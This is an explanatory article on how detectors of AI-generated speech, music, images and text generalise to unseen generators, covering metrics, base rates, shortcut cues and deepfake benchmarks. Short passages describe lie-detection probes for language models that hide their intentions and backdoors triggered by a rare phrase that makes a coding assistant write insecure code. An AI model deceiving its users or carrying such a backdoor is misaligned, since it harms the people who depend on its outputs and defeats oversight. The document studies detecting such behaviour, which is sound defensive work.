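# Source-specific and process-level signatures in detecting AI outputs and AI misbehaviour

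## What are source-specific and process-level signatures?

Detectors of AI-made content and AI misbehaviour rely on signatures, which are measurable traces. A source-specific signature marks one or a few known systems, such as a single speech synthesiser. A process-level signature marks a step or mechanism that many systems share. The difference matters most when a detector is used on a model that did not exist when the detector was built. Researchers have run into this problem when detecting fake speech and music, machine-written text, lying by language models, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model.

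The voice-synthesis company ElevenLabs offers a trained classifier that estimates whether a clip came from its own products. ElevenLabs says the classifier works only on audio from its older text-to-speech models. It warns on its *AI Speech Classifier* web page that results for the newer v3 model are unreliable, so the signature does not cover all of the company's own models.

A test can instead look for traces of upsampling, the step in which a neural network stretches a compact representation into a full-rate waveform. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) showed that common upsampling layers add unintended tones and spectral copies. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the positions of the resulting peaks depend only on the network's architecture, not on its training data or learned weights. So a test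 for these peaks can in principle detect a generator that the test's developers have never heard of, provided the generator upsamples in the same way.

### Scope

A source is the particular system behind an output or a behaviour: one synthesiser, one language model, one method of planting a backdoor. The scope of a signature is the set of sources that carry it. An unseen model is one that supplied no data when developers built the detector or set its threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Watermarks fall outside all this, because a developer puts them there on purpose. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptible or Not?*, draw the same line between active watermarks and passive fingerprints. (ElevenLabs now checks for a watermark first and falls back on the old classifier only if it finds none.)

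Signatures vary in scope, and the narrowest belong to one set of trained weights. Wider ones cover a product version, an architecture family, or a component that several architectures share, and the widest would cover every system that uses a given mechanism. In *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat a pretrained network and its fine-tuned variant as two different models. They sort image generators by their final component, because generators with very different designs often end with the same kind of decoder.

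Upsampling peaks occupy two places on this scale, because many generators produce them but their exact spacing depends on the architecture. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) lists MusicGen and MAGNeT among the music systems with similar marks. A designer can avoid the peaks by switching to nearest-neighbour upsampling, as Pons and colleagues propose.

Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, tested whether synthetic speech can be traced to the architecture and the exact weights that produced it. They trained four text-to-speech architectures from scratch on recordings of a single speaker and kept nine snapshots of each. Adding one official release per architecture gave them 40 sets of weights. To attribute a clip, they extracted features with a large pretrained speech model and looked for the most similar labelled clips. They identified the right architecture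 almost every time, with an F1 of 0.98 (F1 combines missed and mistaken attributions, and 1 is perfect). For the exact weights, F1 was only about 0.5, though guessing among 40 would give 0.025. This suggests that the signature comes mostly from the architecture and partly from the particular weights.

Pîrlogeanu and colleagues then ran test clips through another architecture's vocoder, the separate component that produces the final waveform in most of these systems. F1 for the architecture fell to about 0.6. Fine-tuning on 500 recordings of a new speaker lowered F1 to 0.36 or 0.66, depending on the feature model, when the reference clips came only from the original releases. The apparent signature of an architecture therefore depended partly on its usual vocoder and voice. The study covered only four architectures, and they call the vocoder result preliminary, but it is a good reason not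 to infer a signature's scope from a high score.

What should count as one source is not always obvious. Many speech systems are versions of one architecture that differ only in size, training data or release number. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) attributes much of the confusion between classes to treating these versions as independent categories.

Li and colleagues argue that audible traces, such as the way a generator expresses emotion, will change between releases as developers tune for quality, while inaudible traces may persist because nobody optimises them. In their experiments on ten speech generators, reducing the audio to 10-bit precision cut one attribution system's accuracy by 48.2%, though listeners mostly did not notice the change. The system therefore depended on inaudible detail. Changing the emotion usually reduced accuracy far less, although angry speech from one generator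 reduced it by 18% on one set of recordings. None of the ten generators was a later release of another, so the experiments did not test whether inaudible traces persist across releases.

### What "unseen" means in each field

A fake-audio detector decides whether a recording is genuine or synthetic. When a fake is unlike those in the detector's training data, the usual reason is that it came from a new generator. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) lists new generators among the field's main challenges, because artifacts may differ substantially from one generator to another. A new voice or language can also cause errors, even when the generator is familiar.

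A detector that tries to tell whether a language model wrote a passage has less to work with than an audio detector, because it has only the words and no waveform. A language model samples each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, and a process-level test looks for the statistical patterns this sampling produces. A source-specific classifier may instead rely on the stock phrases of the models whose text it was trained on. For text detection, an unseen model is a language model whose text was not used to build the detector, typically a new release.

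Lie detection concerns behaviour, not authorship. The detector should raise an alarm when the subject model, the language model under examination, asserts something that it internally represents as false. Many such detectors are probes, which are small, often linear classifiers that researchers train on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text). Researchers may apply a detector to a new subject model or to a new kind of lie from a familiar one. For example, they may train a probe on false statements about geography and then use it on a model that hides its intentions in a negotiation.

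In backdoor detection, the defender looks for behaviour that appears only when something triggers it, such as a rare phrase that makes a coding assistant write insecure code. The source here is the method of attack, so an unseen source is a new way of planting a backdoor, even in a model the defender knows well. Researchers usually test these detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. A detector may therefore pick up traces left by the researchers' training recipe, which is also a source.

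### The precedent in computer security

Computer security faced much the same choice decades earlier. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two strategies for noticing a break-in. Signature detection fixes in advance what bad behaviour looks like and searches for it. Anomaly detection builds a picture of what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures. (Security people use "signature" in a narrower sense than the one above, for the pattern of a known threat.)

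The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) illustrates the weakness of the signature approach with a malicious email attachment called "freepics.exe". An attacker can get past a rule that matches only that name by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection can catch threats that nobody has catalogued, but it also flags harmless activity, such as a monthly maintenance job that moves large files, if the job did not run while the system was building its profile of normal activity.

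Axelsson had some evidence for both halves of the trade-off. In a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, signature-based systems detected a much smaller share of previously unknown attacks. Their false alarms did not rise similarly, and Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same between training and test. The anomaly detectors in the comparison had false alarm rates at least ten times what Axelsson calculated to be tolerable, although only one published study of such detectors was suitable to include.

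The parallel is imperfect because a process-level signature describes the suspect mechanism, whereas an anomaly detector describes normality. It is closer to the "state-based" technique in NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems* (2001), in which a single signature covers a group of attacks. Axelsson's remark about more general signatures still applies: they catch more variants of the same behaviour but produce more false alarms. For example, a test for upsampling could flag a genuine audio recording compressed with a neural codec, because the codec may also have passed it through upsampling layers.

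### Measuring a detector

In an invented example, a detector gives each of ten clips a score between 0 and 1. The five fakes score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the five genuine clips score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine clips that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate, which is the share of genuine clips that pass. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance level. All three measures depend on the score threshold for flagging a clip.

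| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.80 |
| 0.32 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.80 |

Balanced accuracy is identical in every row, although a court and a spam filter would want very different rows.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector misses one fake in five and flags one genuine clip in five, so the EER is 20%. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the probability that a random fake scores above a random genuine clip. Five fakes and five genuine clips make 25 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

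The scores might all halve if the clips came from an unfamiliar generator over a bad phone line. The order of the clips would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.88 and the EER still 20%. But the highest score would be 0.475, so a detector with its threshold at 0.50 would flag nothing. Its TPR would be zero and its balanced accuracy 0.5. AUROC and EER measure how well the scores could separate fake from genuine clips at the right threshold, not how well the detector performs at the threshold it has.

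### Why most alarms can be false

None of these figures takes account of how rare fakes are. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake, with a detector whose TPR is 90% and whose FPR is 1%. It flags 90 of the fakes. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 genuine recordings, which is 999. Of 1,089 alarms, only 90 are correct, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of fakes in the material,

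P(fake | alarm) = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is small, the share of alarms that are correct depends more on the false positive rate (FPR) than on the true positive rate (TPR). Raising the detector's TPR to 100% would increase that share only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the FPR to 0.1% would increase it to about 47%.

People tend to ignore π, which is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. In Axelsson's scenario, a small computer installation logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that misses none of these records needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

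A detector's alarms are more reliable when fakes are more common. If users have reported a batch of recordings as suspicious and half of them are fake, about 99% of the alarms from the detector in the platform example will be correct. So whether a broad signature is worth its extra false alarms depends a good deal on where someone plans to use it.

### Two distinctions that cut across this one

A detector can be process-level or source-specific whether or not it trains a classifier. The music detector in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* isolates the spectral peaks that upsampling produces, a process-level signature, and then applies a trained classifier to them. The matching method of Pîrlogeanu and colleagues trains no classifier of its own, but it is source-specific because it depends on traces of particular architectures and vocoders.

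Negroni and colleagues trained one network to tell 41 speech generators apart and a second to judge whether two clips share a source. The second task had an equal error rate (EER) of 10.5% on 41 other generators from the same collection, and 25.6% and 31.1% on two other collections. The traces are specific to each generator, but the system can still compare two clips from a generator it was not trained on. It cannot use a match alone to identify that generator or to establish that a single clip is fake.

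Detectors also differ in the access they need: some examine only outputs, and others need a model's internals. In 2001, NIST drew a similar distinction for intrusion detectors, treating where they get their information separately from how they analyse it. Software on the host machine can observe attacks that are invisible from the network, but an attacker may be able to disable it there. For AI systems, the practical limit is usually permission. Anyone with an audio file can test it for upsampling peaks, but a lie probe needs the subject model's activations, which a company that offers its model only through an interface may not share. A detector with access to internals may still have a narrow scope, since a probe trained on one model's activations may have picked up something peculiar to that model.

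## How is a detector tested on a model it has not seen?

Researchers have three main ways to test a detector on unseen generators. They can leave one generator out of the training data, test on a dataset someone else compiled, or test on models released after the training data was collected. Error rates usually rise in all three, but not always for the same reason.

### Leaving one generator out

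Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes*, tested a detector of AI-generated music on providers it had not seen. Their dataset has 300 genuine tracks and 4,468 generated ones from 12 providers, and each generated track imitates the style of a genuine one. The detector extracts features from ten-second segments with a large pretrained speech model and passes them to a linear classifier. They trained it on 11 providers, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for every provider. For comparison, they also trained a version on all 12. The mean equal error rate (EER) was 22.33% for an unseen provider and 15.06% for a seen one.

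The loss varied a great deal between providers, as a selection shows:

| Provider | EER when seen (%) | EER when unseen (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm | 8.95 | 11.38 | 2.43 |
| Suno | 13.45 | 16.45 | 3.00 |
| Brev | 13.92 | 17.05 | 3.13 |
| Udio | 15.56 | 24.88 | 9.32 |
| MusicGen | 12.62 | 22.81 | 10.19 |
| Mubert | 21.69 | 33.16 | 11.47 |

Detection of Suno and Brev probably got little worse when each was left out of training because the two resemble each other. When Pascu and colleagues trained a classifier to name the provider, it attributed 26% of Brev's segments to Suno and 27% of Suno's to Brev. Leaving out Brev therefore still left similar segments from Suno in the training data. DiffRhythm needs a different explanation, because the same classifier recognised it more reliably than any other provider (94% of its segments). Its output seems to carry both a distinctive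 signature and traces shared with other generators.

Both figures for a provider use genuine tracks from the same collection, so unfamiliar music cannot account for the loss. But the result is a poor guide to the detector's performance on a new kind of generator, because all 12 providers were available at about the same time and a held-out provider may be closely related to one of the other 11. Holding out whole families of related systems would be a stricter test, but it is uncertain which commercial systems belong together.

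### Testing on another dataset

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another. This is closer to real use because the generators, recording conditions and genuine material are all new at once, but that also makes the result harder to interpret. Pascu and colleagues trained their detector on an older music dataset, AIME, and its equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.85% on AIME to 30.68% on Echoes. Yet six of the seven provider families in AIME also appear in Echoes, although partly in different versions. They think Echoes was difficult mainly because they had matched its fakes closely to genuine tracks.

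The fakes in a new dataset can also come from the same process as the fakes a detector was trained on. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on 19 datasets of fake faces. On ten datasets, in which every generator pastes a generated face into a real frame, the best of them had a mean AUROC of 0.962. On five others, in which the generator synthesises the whole frame, none of them averaged more than 0.781. Face detectors usually train on a dataset that contains only pasted faces, and they learn the traces of pasting, which are a process-level signature. Someone who had tested only on the first ten datasets could easily have mistaken these traces for a universal signature.

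Pooling results makes such failures harder to see. If a researcher reports one EER for a dataset that combines many speech synthesisers, a single threshold applies to all of them, and those with few clips barely affect the result. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) calculated a separate EER for each of 164 synthesisers, paired in turn with nine sets of genuine speech. The best of their three detectors had an average EER of 8%, but the average for the hardest synthesiser in each set was 64%. Because an attacker can choose the synthesiser, the 64% figure may be more relevant.

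### Testing on later models

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, arranged 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 in order of release and divided them into nine groups of four. They trained detectors on the first group and tested them on the second, then added the second group to the training data and tested on the third, and so on. Performance fell most when the detectors were first tested on the Stable Diffusion models. It fell less on some forerunners of those models, including Latent Diffusion and Glide. The largest drops therefore came when the architecture changed, as one would expect if the detectors had learned signatures of architecture families.

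Because this design reconstructs the past, later knowledge is hard to keep out completely. The detectors start from general-purpose vision models. One of these, DINOv2, came out in 2023, after most of the generators in the test. A cleaner version tests a detector after a new model's release but before the detector's next update, as *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) did with a commercial text detector.

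Release date by itself is a poor measure of novelty, because a generator released last week may be a minor revision of an old one. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) expected detectors to be worse calibrated on later generators (a calibrated detector that gives many images a score of 0.9 is correct on about 90% of them). The trend disappeared after Biswas adjusted for how well the detector could separate fake images from genuine ones on each generator. Images from newer generators may still be harder to separate from genuine ones.

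Researchers can check whether a test set is difficult for reasons other than novelty by including some generators the detector was trained on. The image dataset *REALIS* (2026) has the same five generators in its training, validation and test sets, so researchers can compare seen and unseen generators within the same test.

Most of these tests report EER or AUROC, so they do not show whether a detector's existing threshold still works on the new model. The choice of measure can also change which detector looks better. In the tests by Pellegrini and colleagues, a fine-tuned DINOv2 had a higher average AUROC than a fine-tuned CLIP, another vision model, on the next group of generators (0.942 against 0.920), but slightly lower accuracy (84.1% against 85.3%).

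### Hardness and difference

When a detector does worse on new data, the new fakes may simply be better. Or they may be no better, and the detector may have learned cues that do not apply to them. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, proposed a way to measure the two effects separately. Let E(A → B) be the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. If D is the original dataset and D′ the new one, the performance gap is

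gap = E(D → D′) − E(D → D)

and it splits into two parts:

hardness = E(D′ → D′) − E(D → D)

difference = E(D → D′) − E(D′ → D′)

Hardness is the extra error on D′ that remains even for a detector trained on D′. Difference is the extra error that comes from having trained on D instead. The term E(D′ → D′) cancels when the two parts are added, so they always sum to the gap. (The equation in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, but its tables give losses as positive numbers, as here.)

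For D, Müller, Evans and colleagues used the dataset of ASVspoof 2019, one of a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. They made the first D′ by cutting the same recordings from eight seconds to a quarter of a second. For RawNet2, a neural network that works directly on the waveform, the result was

33.4 = 30.4 + 3.0

When RawNet2 was trained on long clips, its equal error rate (EER) was 33.4 points higher on quarter-second clips than on long ones. A RawNet2 trained on the short clips still did 30.4 points worse on them than one trained and tested on long clips, so most of the loss came from short clips being harder to classify. A quarter of a second apparently does not contain enough evidence for this detector. Training on short clips would have recovered only 3 points, and even that is uncertain because the estimate had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs. By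 contrast, for a detector based on the speech recogniser Whisper, the difference between training and test clips accounted for 16.6 of the 25.1 points lost.

Another D′ was In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from social media and video platforms. For a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained on unlabelled audio, the result was

30.3 = 0.1 + 30.2

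The same kind of detector, when trained on In-the-Wild, did almost exactly as well on that dataset as the original had done on ASVspoof 2019. Nearly all of the original's drop in performance therefore came from training on a different dataset, not from the new recordings being harder. Müller, Evans and colleagues conclude that making detectors larger is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

"Not harder" has a limited meaning, though, because a detector trained on part of In-the-Wild and tested on the rest has seen examples from the same collection, probably including the same synthesisers and speakers. If the collection has quirks that distinguish the fakes from real speech, the detector can learn those too. E(D′ → D′) will then be low, so hardness will look small and difference will look large.

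The decomposition can also reveal a problem where there seems to be none. The detector that Pascu and colleagues trained on Echoes had an EER of 15.32% on Echoes and 15.24% on another music dataset, SONICS. It appears to have transferred perfectly. But a detector trained on SONICS had an EER of only 4.79% there, so the calculation is

−0.08 = −10.53 + 10.45

SONICS is much easier than Echoes, and this hid a loss of more than ten points from unfamiliar data.

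### When the cue points the wrong way

Müller, Evans and colleagues found that the EER of the smallest of their four detectors, a convolutional network called LCNN, was on average 78.2 points higher on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof 2019. An EER cannot be below zero, so LCNN's average EER on In-the-Wild must have been at least 78.2%, which is far worse than guessing.

At an EER of 78%, the detector flags 78% of the genuine clips and misses 78% of the fakes. Reversing all its verdicts would cut the error rate to 22%. So the detector is responding to something that does separate the two classes, but in the opposite direction from the one it learned. Suppose the genuine clips in the training data had more background noise than the fakes, and the detector learned to treat noise as a sign that a clip is genuine. If the new dataset has clean genuine recordings and noisy fakes, the detector will get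 most of them wrong.

Such reversals are not rare. When Kwok and colleagues paired each set of genuine speech with its hardest synthesiser, two of their three detectors had EERs of 98% or 99% on interview recordings, meaning their verdicts were almost perfectly inverted. Reversing the verdicts is little help in practice, because a user needs labelled examples from the new source to know that the cue has flipped.

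### New fakes or new genuine recordings?

A large difference part can have causes other than unfamiliar generators, because a new dataset also changes the speakers, the microphones, the channel and the genuine recordings. One of the test sets that Müller, Evans and colleagues used contains audio from the same generators as ASVspoof 2019, sent through real telephone systems. Although this set has no new generators, difference still accounted for 9.9 to 15.9 points, depending on the detector.

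The choice of genuine recordings can greatly affect a detector's error rate. Kwok and colleagues kept the fakes from their 164 synthesisers fixed and changed only the genuine speech. One detector's average EER was 1% with news sentences read aloud and 22% with one of the two sets of interviews. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, regrouped the same results by year and found that errors rose sharply for fakes from 2024, especially when the genuine speech was conversational. The years appear to be those of the datasets, not of the individual synthesisers, so the rise may partly reflect how researchers compiled the newer datasets.

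The obvious experiment is to change the fakes and the genuine recordings separately. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SynSFX*, did this with sound effects such as footsteps and rain. They took two existing detectors: AASIST, which its developers built for speech, and EAT-AASIST, which already had some training on environmental sounds. They fine-tuned each on fakes from seven generators, either alone or together with fake and genuine speech. The unseen fakes came from a commercial generator, and the unseen genuine clips came from UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds. The table gives the EER for every combination:

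| Detector and fine-tuning data | Both seen | Only genuine clips unseen | Only fakes unseen | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, sound effects | 3.23% | 4.28% | 30.21% | 26.17% |
| AASIST, sound effects and speech | 3.76% | 5.43% | 34.33% | 37.23% |
| EAT-AASIST, sound effects | 2.36% | 2.16% | 25.63% | 30.13% |
| EAT-AASIST, sound effects and speech | 2.45% | 2.16% | 27.50% | 32.19% |

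Changing only the fakes raised the EER by 23 to 31 points, while changing only the genuine clips moved it by less than 2 points. (The two entries of 2.16% are identical on all four measures in the paper, so one may be a copying error.) Changing the genuine clips had a somewhat larger effect when the fakes were also unfamiliar. It raised the EER by 3 to 5 points in three rows but lowered it by 4 in the first row, presumably because that detector could more easily tell city sounds from the new fakes.

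This is good evidence that an unfamiliar generator can cause most of a detector's failure by itself. But Li, Yu and colleagues tested only one new generator and one new collection of genuine audio, with 1,113 clips in total. The range of results that Kwok and colleagues found across nine sets of genuine speech suggests that another collection might have worsened detection more than UrbanSound8K did.

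The experiment also does not show whether the commercial generator's clips were harder to detect or only different, because no detector trained on them. The Echoes results allow a rough answer to both questions, because the genuine tracks stay the same and the results include an EER for each provider when the detector has trained on it. Mubert's EER when unseen is 33.16%, which is 18.1 points above the average for seen providers. About 6.6 of those points remain when the detector has trained on Mubert, so the other 11.5 come from its being unseen.

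### The silence shortcut

Sometimes a detector does well on unseen generators by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset but has little to do with the task. In ASVspoof 2019, the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes, because developers usually trim the silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech systems, and the systems then produce speech with little silence around it. A detector can use the length of these silences to tell genuine recordings from fakes.

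Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence. It had an EER of 15.1% on the challenge's evaluation set. They then tested whether more capable detectors were using the same information. A recurrent network trained on the original recordings had an EER of 7.35%, which rose to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from the test clips. RawNet2's EER was 3.6% when they trained it on the original recordings and 15.5% when they trained it on trimmed ones.

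Trimming probably exaggerates the effect a little, because it also removes the faint background and microphone noise in a recorded silence. A synthesiser may imitate that noise badly, and a detector can reasonably use the difference. But the single-number network had no access to the noise and still did far better than chance.

The evaluation set includes synthesisers that are absent from the training data, so it should have exposed a cue that worked only on familiar sources. The silence cue did better there than on the challenge's development set, where its EER was 31.1%, because many of the evaluation set's synthesisers left very little silence. The cue worked across many synthesisers in the dataset, so it would have looked like a process-level signature. Yet anyone could defeat it by adding half a second of quiet background noise to a fake, and a trimmed genuine clip would look suspicious.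 In FakeAVCeleb, a dataset of fake videos that *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) examines, the fake audio begins with silence and the genuine audio does not, so a detector that had learned the ASVspoof cue would mistake fake clips for genuine ones and genuine clips for fakes.

Müller, Evans and colleagues trimmed the silence from all their data for this reason, so the reversed scores of their smallest detector must have another cause. But researchers can remove only the shortcuts they know about. A more general precaution is to make the real and fake training examples as similar as possible except in how they were generated. Yermakov and colleagues pair every fake face with the real frame it was made from and apply the same random flips, blurring and compression to both.

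## Why did speech deepfake detectors fail on new synthesisers, and what improved them?

Speech deepfake detectors built around 2020 failed on new synthesisers largely because their training data covered only a few synthesisers and one collection of studio recordings. The biggest improvements came from using models pretrained on huge amounts of speech and from training on a much wider range of fakes. The best error rate on one well-known test has fallen from 34% to about 1%, but error rates on newer fakes can still exceed 25%.

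### How synthesisers work and what traces they leave

Most text-to-speech systems have two main parts. An acoustic model converts the text into a spectrogram, which represents the sound's energy in each frequency band over time. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Voice-conversion systems, which make a recording of one person sound like someone else, usually end with a vocoder too. Some newer synthesisers instead use a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into a short code and reconstructs the audio from it. These synthesisers generate the code, and the codec's decoder turns it into sound.

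Any of these parts can leave traces. Acoustic models often smooth the spectrogram too much, which makes the speech sound muffled, because training favours predictions close to the average. Spectrograms usually leave out phase, the relative timing of the waves that make up a sound, so a vocoder has to reconstruct it and may do so badly. The vocoder's upsampling layers can also add tones. An older method, unit selection, joins snippets of recorded speech and can leave jumps in pitch or loudness.

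Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, built a small detector for each of these five traces. They trained each one on genuine recordings and on copies in which they had simulated the trace, and used actual deepfakes only to put the five scores on a common scale. They then tested each detector on a synthesiser likely to show its trace. The smoothing and phase detectors had equal error rates (EERs) of 6.6% and 6.2%, and the other three had EERs between 23% and 29%. All five together had an EER of 19.76% on text-to-speech fakes from ASVspoof 2019, which is poor by current standards but far better than chance, even though the detectors were trained only on simulated traces.

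Some of these traces are disappearing. In the newer ASVspoof 5 dataset, the loudness trace had mostly gone and the tones were largely confined to one family of synthesisers, though the smoothing and phase detectors still scored fakes higher than genuine speech on average. On SpoofCeleb, whose genuine speech comes from everyday recordings rather than a studio, the smoothing detector scored genuine clips higher on average (0.31) than fakes (0.24), so real recordings can evidently sound "over-smoothed" too.

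### The ASVspoof challenges

The "ASV" in ASVspoof stands for automatic speaker verification, the technology that lets a bank recognise a customer's voice, and the challenge organisers call each synthesiser an "attack" on it. The 2019 dataset became the standard for training detectors. According to Zhang, Jiang and Duan's *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection* (2020), the training set has 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes from six attacks. The evaluation set has fakes from 13 other attacks. Eleven of these use algorithms that are not in the training set, and the other two use algorithms from the training set but were trained on different data.

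*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) describes a typical detector as having a front end that converts the waveform into features and a classifier that converts those features into a single score. Training adjusts the classifier, and often the front end, to separate clips labelled genuine from those labelled fake. The detector can therefore learn to rely on any difference between the two groups, including the difference in silences in ASVspoof 2019. Negroni, Wang and colleagues combined five detectors and got an equal error rate (EER) of 19.76%. Adding a sixth that used only silence lengths reduced the EER to about 12%.

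### The failure on In-the-Wild

In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve detectors from earlier research and trained them on ASVspoof 2019. They then tested the detectors on In-the-Wild, a dataset they had compiled of 58 speakers, with 20.7 hours of genuine speech and 17.2 hours of fakes. The fakes came from online clips openly presented as fake. For each speaker, the researchers looked for genuine clips that resembled the fakes in style and background noise.

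EERs on In-the-Wild were generally 200 to 1,000 percent higher than on ASVspoof's own evaluation set, and many detectors did no better than guessing. For some detectors, the EER rose even more. RawGAT-ST's rose about thirtyfold, from 1.2%, the lowest on ASVspoof, to 37.2%.

The best detector on In-the-Wild was RawNet2, with an EER of 33.9%. Müller, Czempin and colleagues retrained it on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the evaluation set. This raised the number of attacks from six to 19 but only reduced its EER to 33.1%. They note that every part of ASVspoof 2019 takes its genuine speech from the same set of studio recordings, VCTK. Adding synthesisers helped little while everything else about the recordings stayed the same. This fits the later finding that In-the-Wild differed from ASVspoof 2019 but was not much harder.

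### Features from pretrained speech models

Using a front end already trained on far more speech can make a detector less dependent on its own training set. Wav2vec 2.0, for example, learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings from the rest. A multilingual version, XLS-R, learned from about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, according to *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025).

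Yang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Audio Deepfake Detection System via Multi-View Feature*, compared 14 kinds of feature using the same classifier, trained each time on ASVspoof 2019. On In-the-Wild, all five hand-crafted features, such as ordinary spectrograms, had EERs above 50%. Features from XLS-R gave 29.19%, and those from HuBERT, another pretrained speech model, gave 27.48%. Combining three pretrained speech models lowered the EER to 24.27%.

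Pretraining data also mattered. Features from AudioMAE, which was pretrained on general audio and not mainly on speech, gave an EER of 75.40%. Whisper's features still gave an EER of 42.73%, despite its training on a vast amount of speech. Yang and colleagues suggest that these features concentrate on what was said and lose detail about the sound itself. The classifier matters too. They quote other researchers' results, in which XLS-R features gave EERs between 37% and 46%.

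Pretrained features therefore helped a lot, but a detector that gets a quarter of clips wrong is not very useful. These features soon became common anyway. For instance, the *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) uses three pretrained speech models instead of hand-crafted features.

### One-class training

An ordinary classifier learns what genuine and fake speech are like. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because fakes will keep changing while genuine speech will not. Pure one-class training uses only genuine speech and treats anything unlike it as suspect. Zhang and colleagues also train on fakes, but their method does not require the fakes to resemble each other.

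The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Training also learns one reference direction for genuine speech. The score s is the cosine of the angle between the clip's arrow and that direction, so it is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. The training loss for each clip is

genuine: log(1 + exp(20 × (0.9 − s)))

fake: log(1 + exp(20 × (s − 0.2)))

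A genuine clip with a score of 0.5 has a loss of about 8, so training moves it towards the reference direction. A fake with the same score has a loss of about 6, so training moves it away. Once a fake's score is well below 0.2, its loss is almost zero wherever it points. Training therefore gathers genuine clips into a tight cluster and lets fakes lie anywhere outside it.

With the same network and input features, this method had an EER of 2.19% on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, compared with 4.69% for ordinary training. Both had EERs below 0.5% on attacks from the training set. Much of the gain came from the hardest attack, on which the EER fell from 23.48% to 9.22%, and the new method was slightly worse on several easy attacks. Drawing a boundary around genuine speech after ordinary training lowered the EER only to 4.44%, so the benefit came from changing how the network learned its features.

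All these results are on ASVspoof 2019, where many fakes can be detected from their silences, so they are weak evidence about new synthesisers elsewhere. A single cluster also fits genuine speech poorly, because speech varies with the speaker, the microphone and the room and naturally forms several clusters. *SAMO* (2022) warns that if training squeezes these into one, an unfamiliar fake may fall between them and pass as genuine, so it uses several centres instead.

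### Fakes made with vocoders

A third approach is to make better training fakes. ASVspoof 2019 took more than ten organisations six months to build, and a full synthesiser takes a lot of work to set up. In *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, Wang and Yamagishi (2022) used only the last stage of a synthesiser, the vocoder. They computed a spectrogram from each genuine clip, passed it through a vocoder, and labelled the result fake. The words, speaker and timing stay almost the same, so the detector cannot rely on silence lengths. The remaining difference is mostly the vocoder's trace, which complete synthesisers with similar vocoders should share.

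They used four vocoders to make four fakes of each of the 2,580 genuine training clips in ASVspoof 2019, one per vocoder, and trained a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end. The table gives its EER on In-the-Wild. Augmentation means adding noise and distortion to the training clips. The contrastive loss is an extra training objective that makes the detector's representations of clips more similar when they share a label and less similar when one is genuine and the other fake.

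| Training method | ASVspoof 2019 fakes | Vocoder-made fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.65% | 19.45% |
| With augmentation | 16.17% | 12.08% |
| With augmentation and contrastive loss | 17.07% | 9.37% |
| As above, with each genuine clip beside its own fakes | not applicable | 7.55% |

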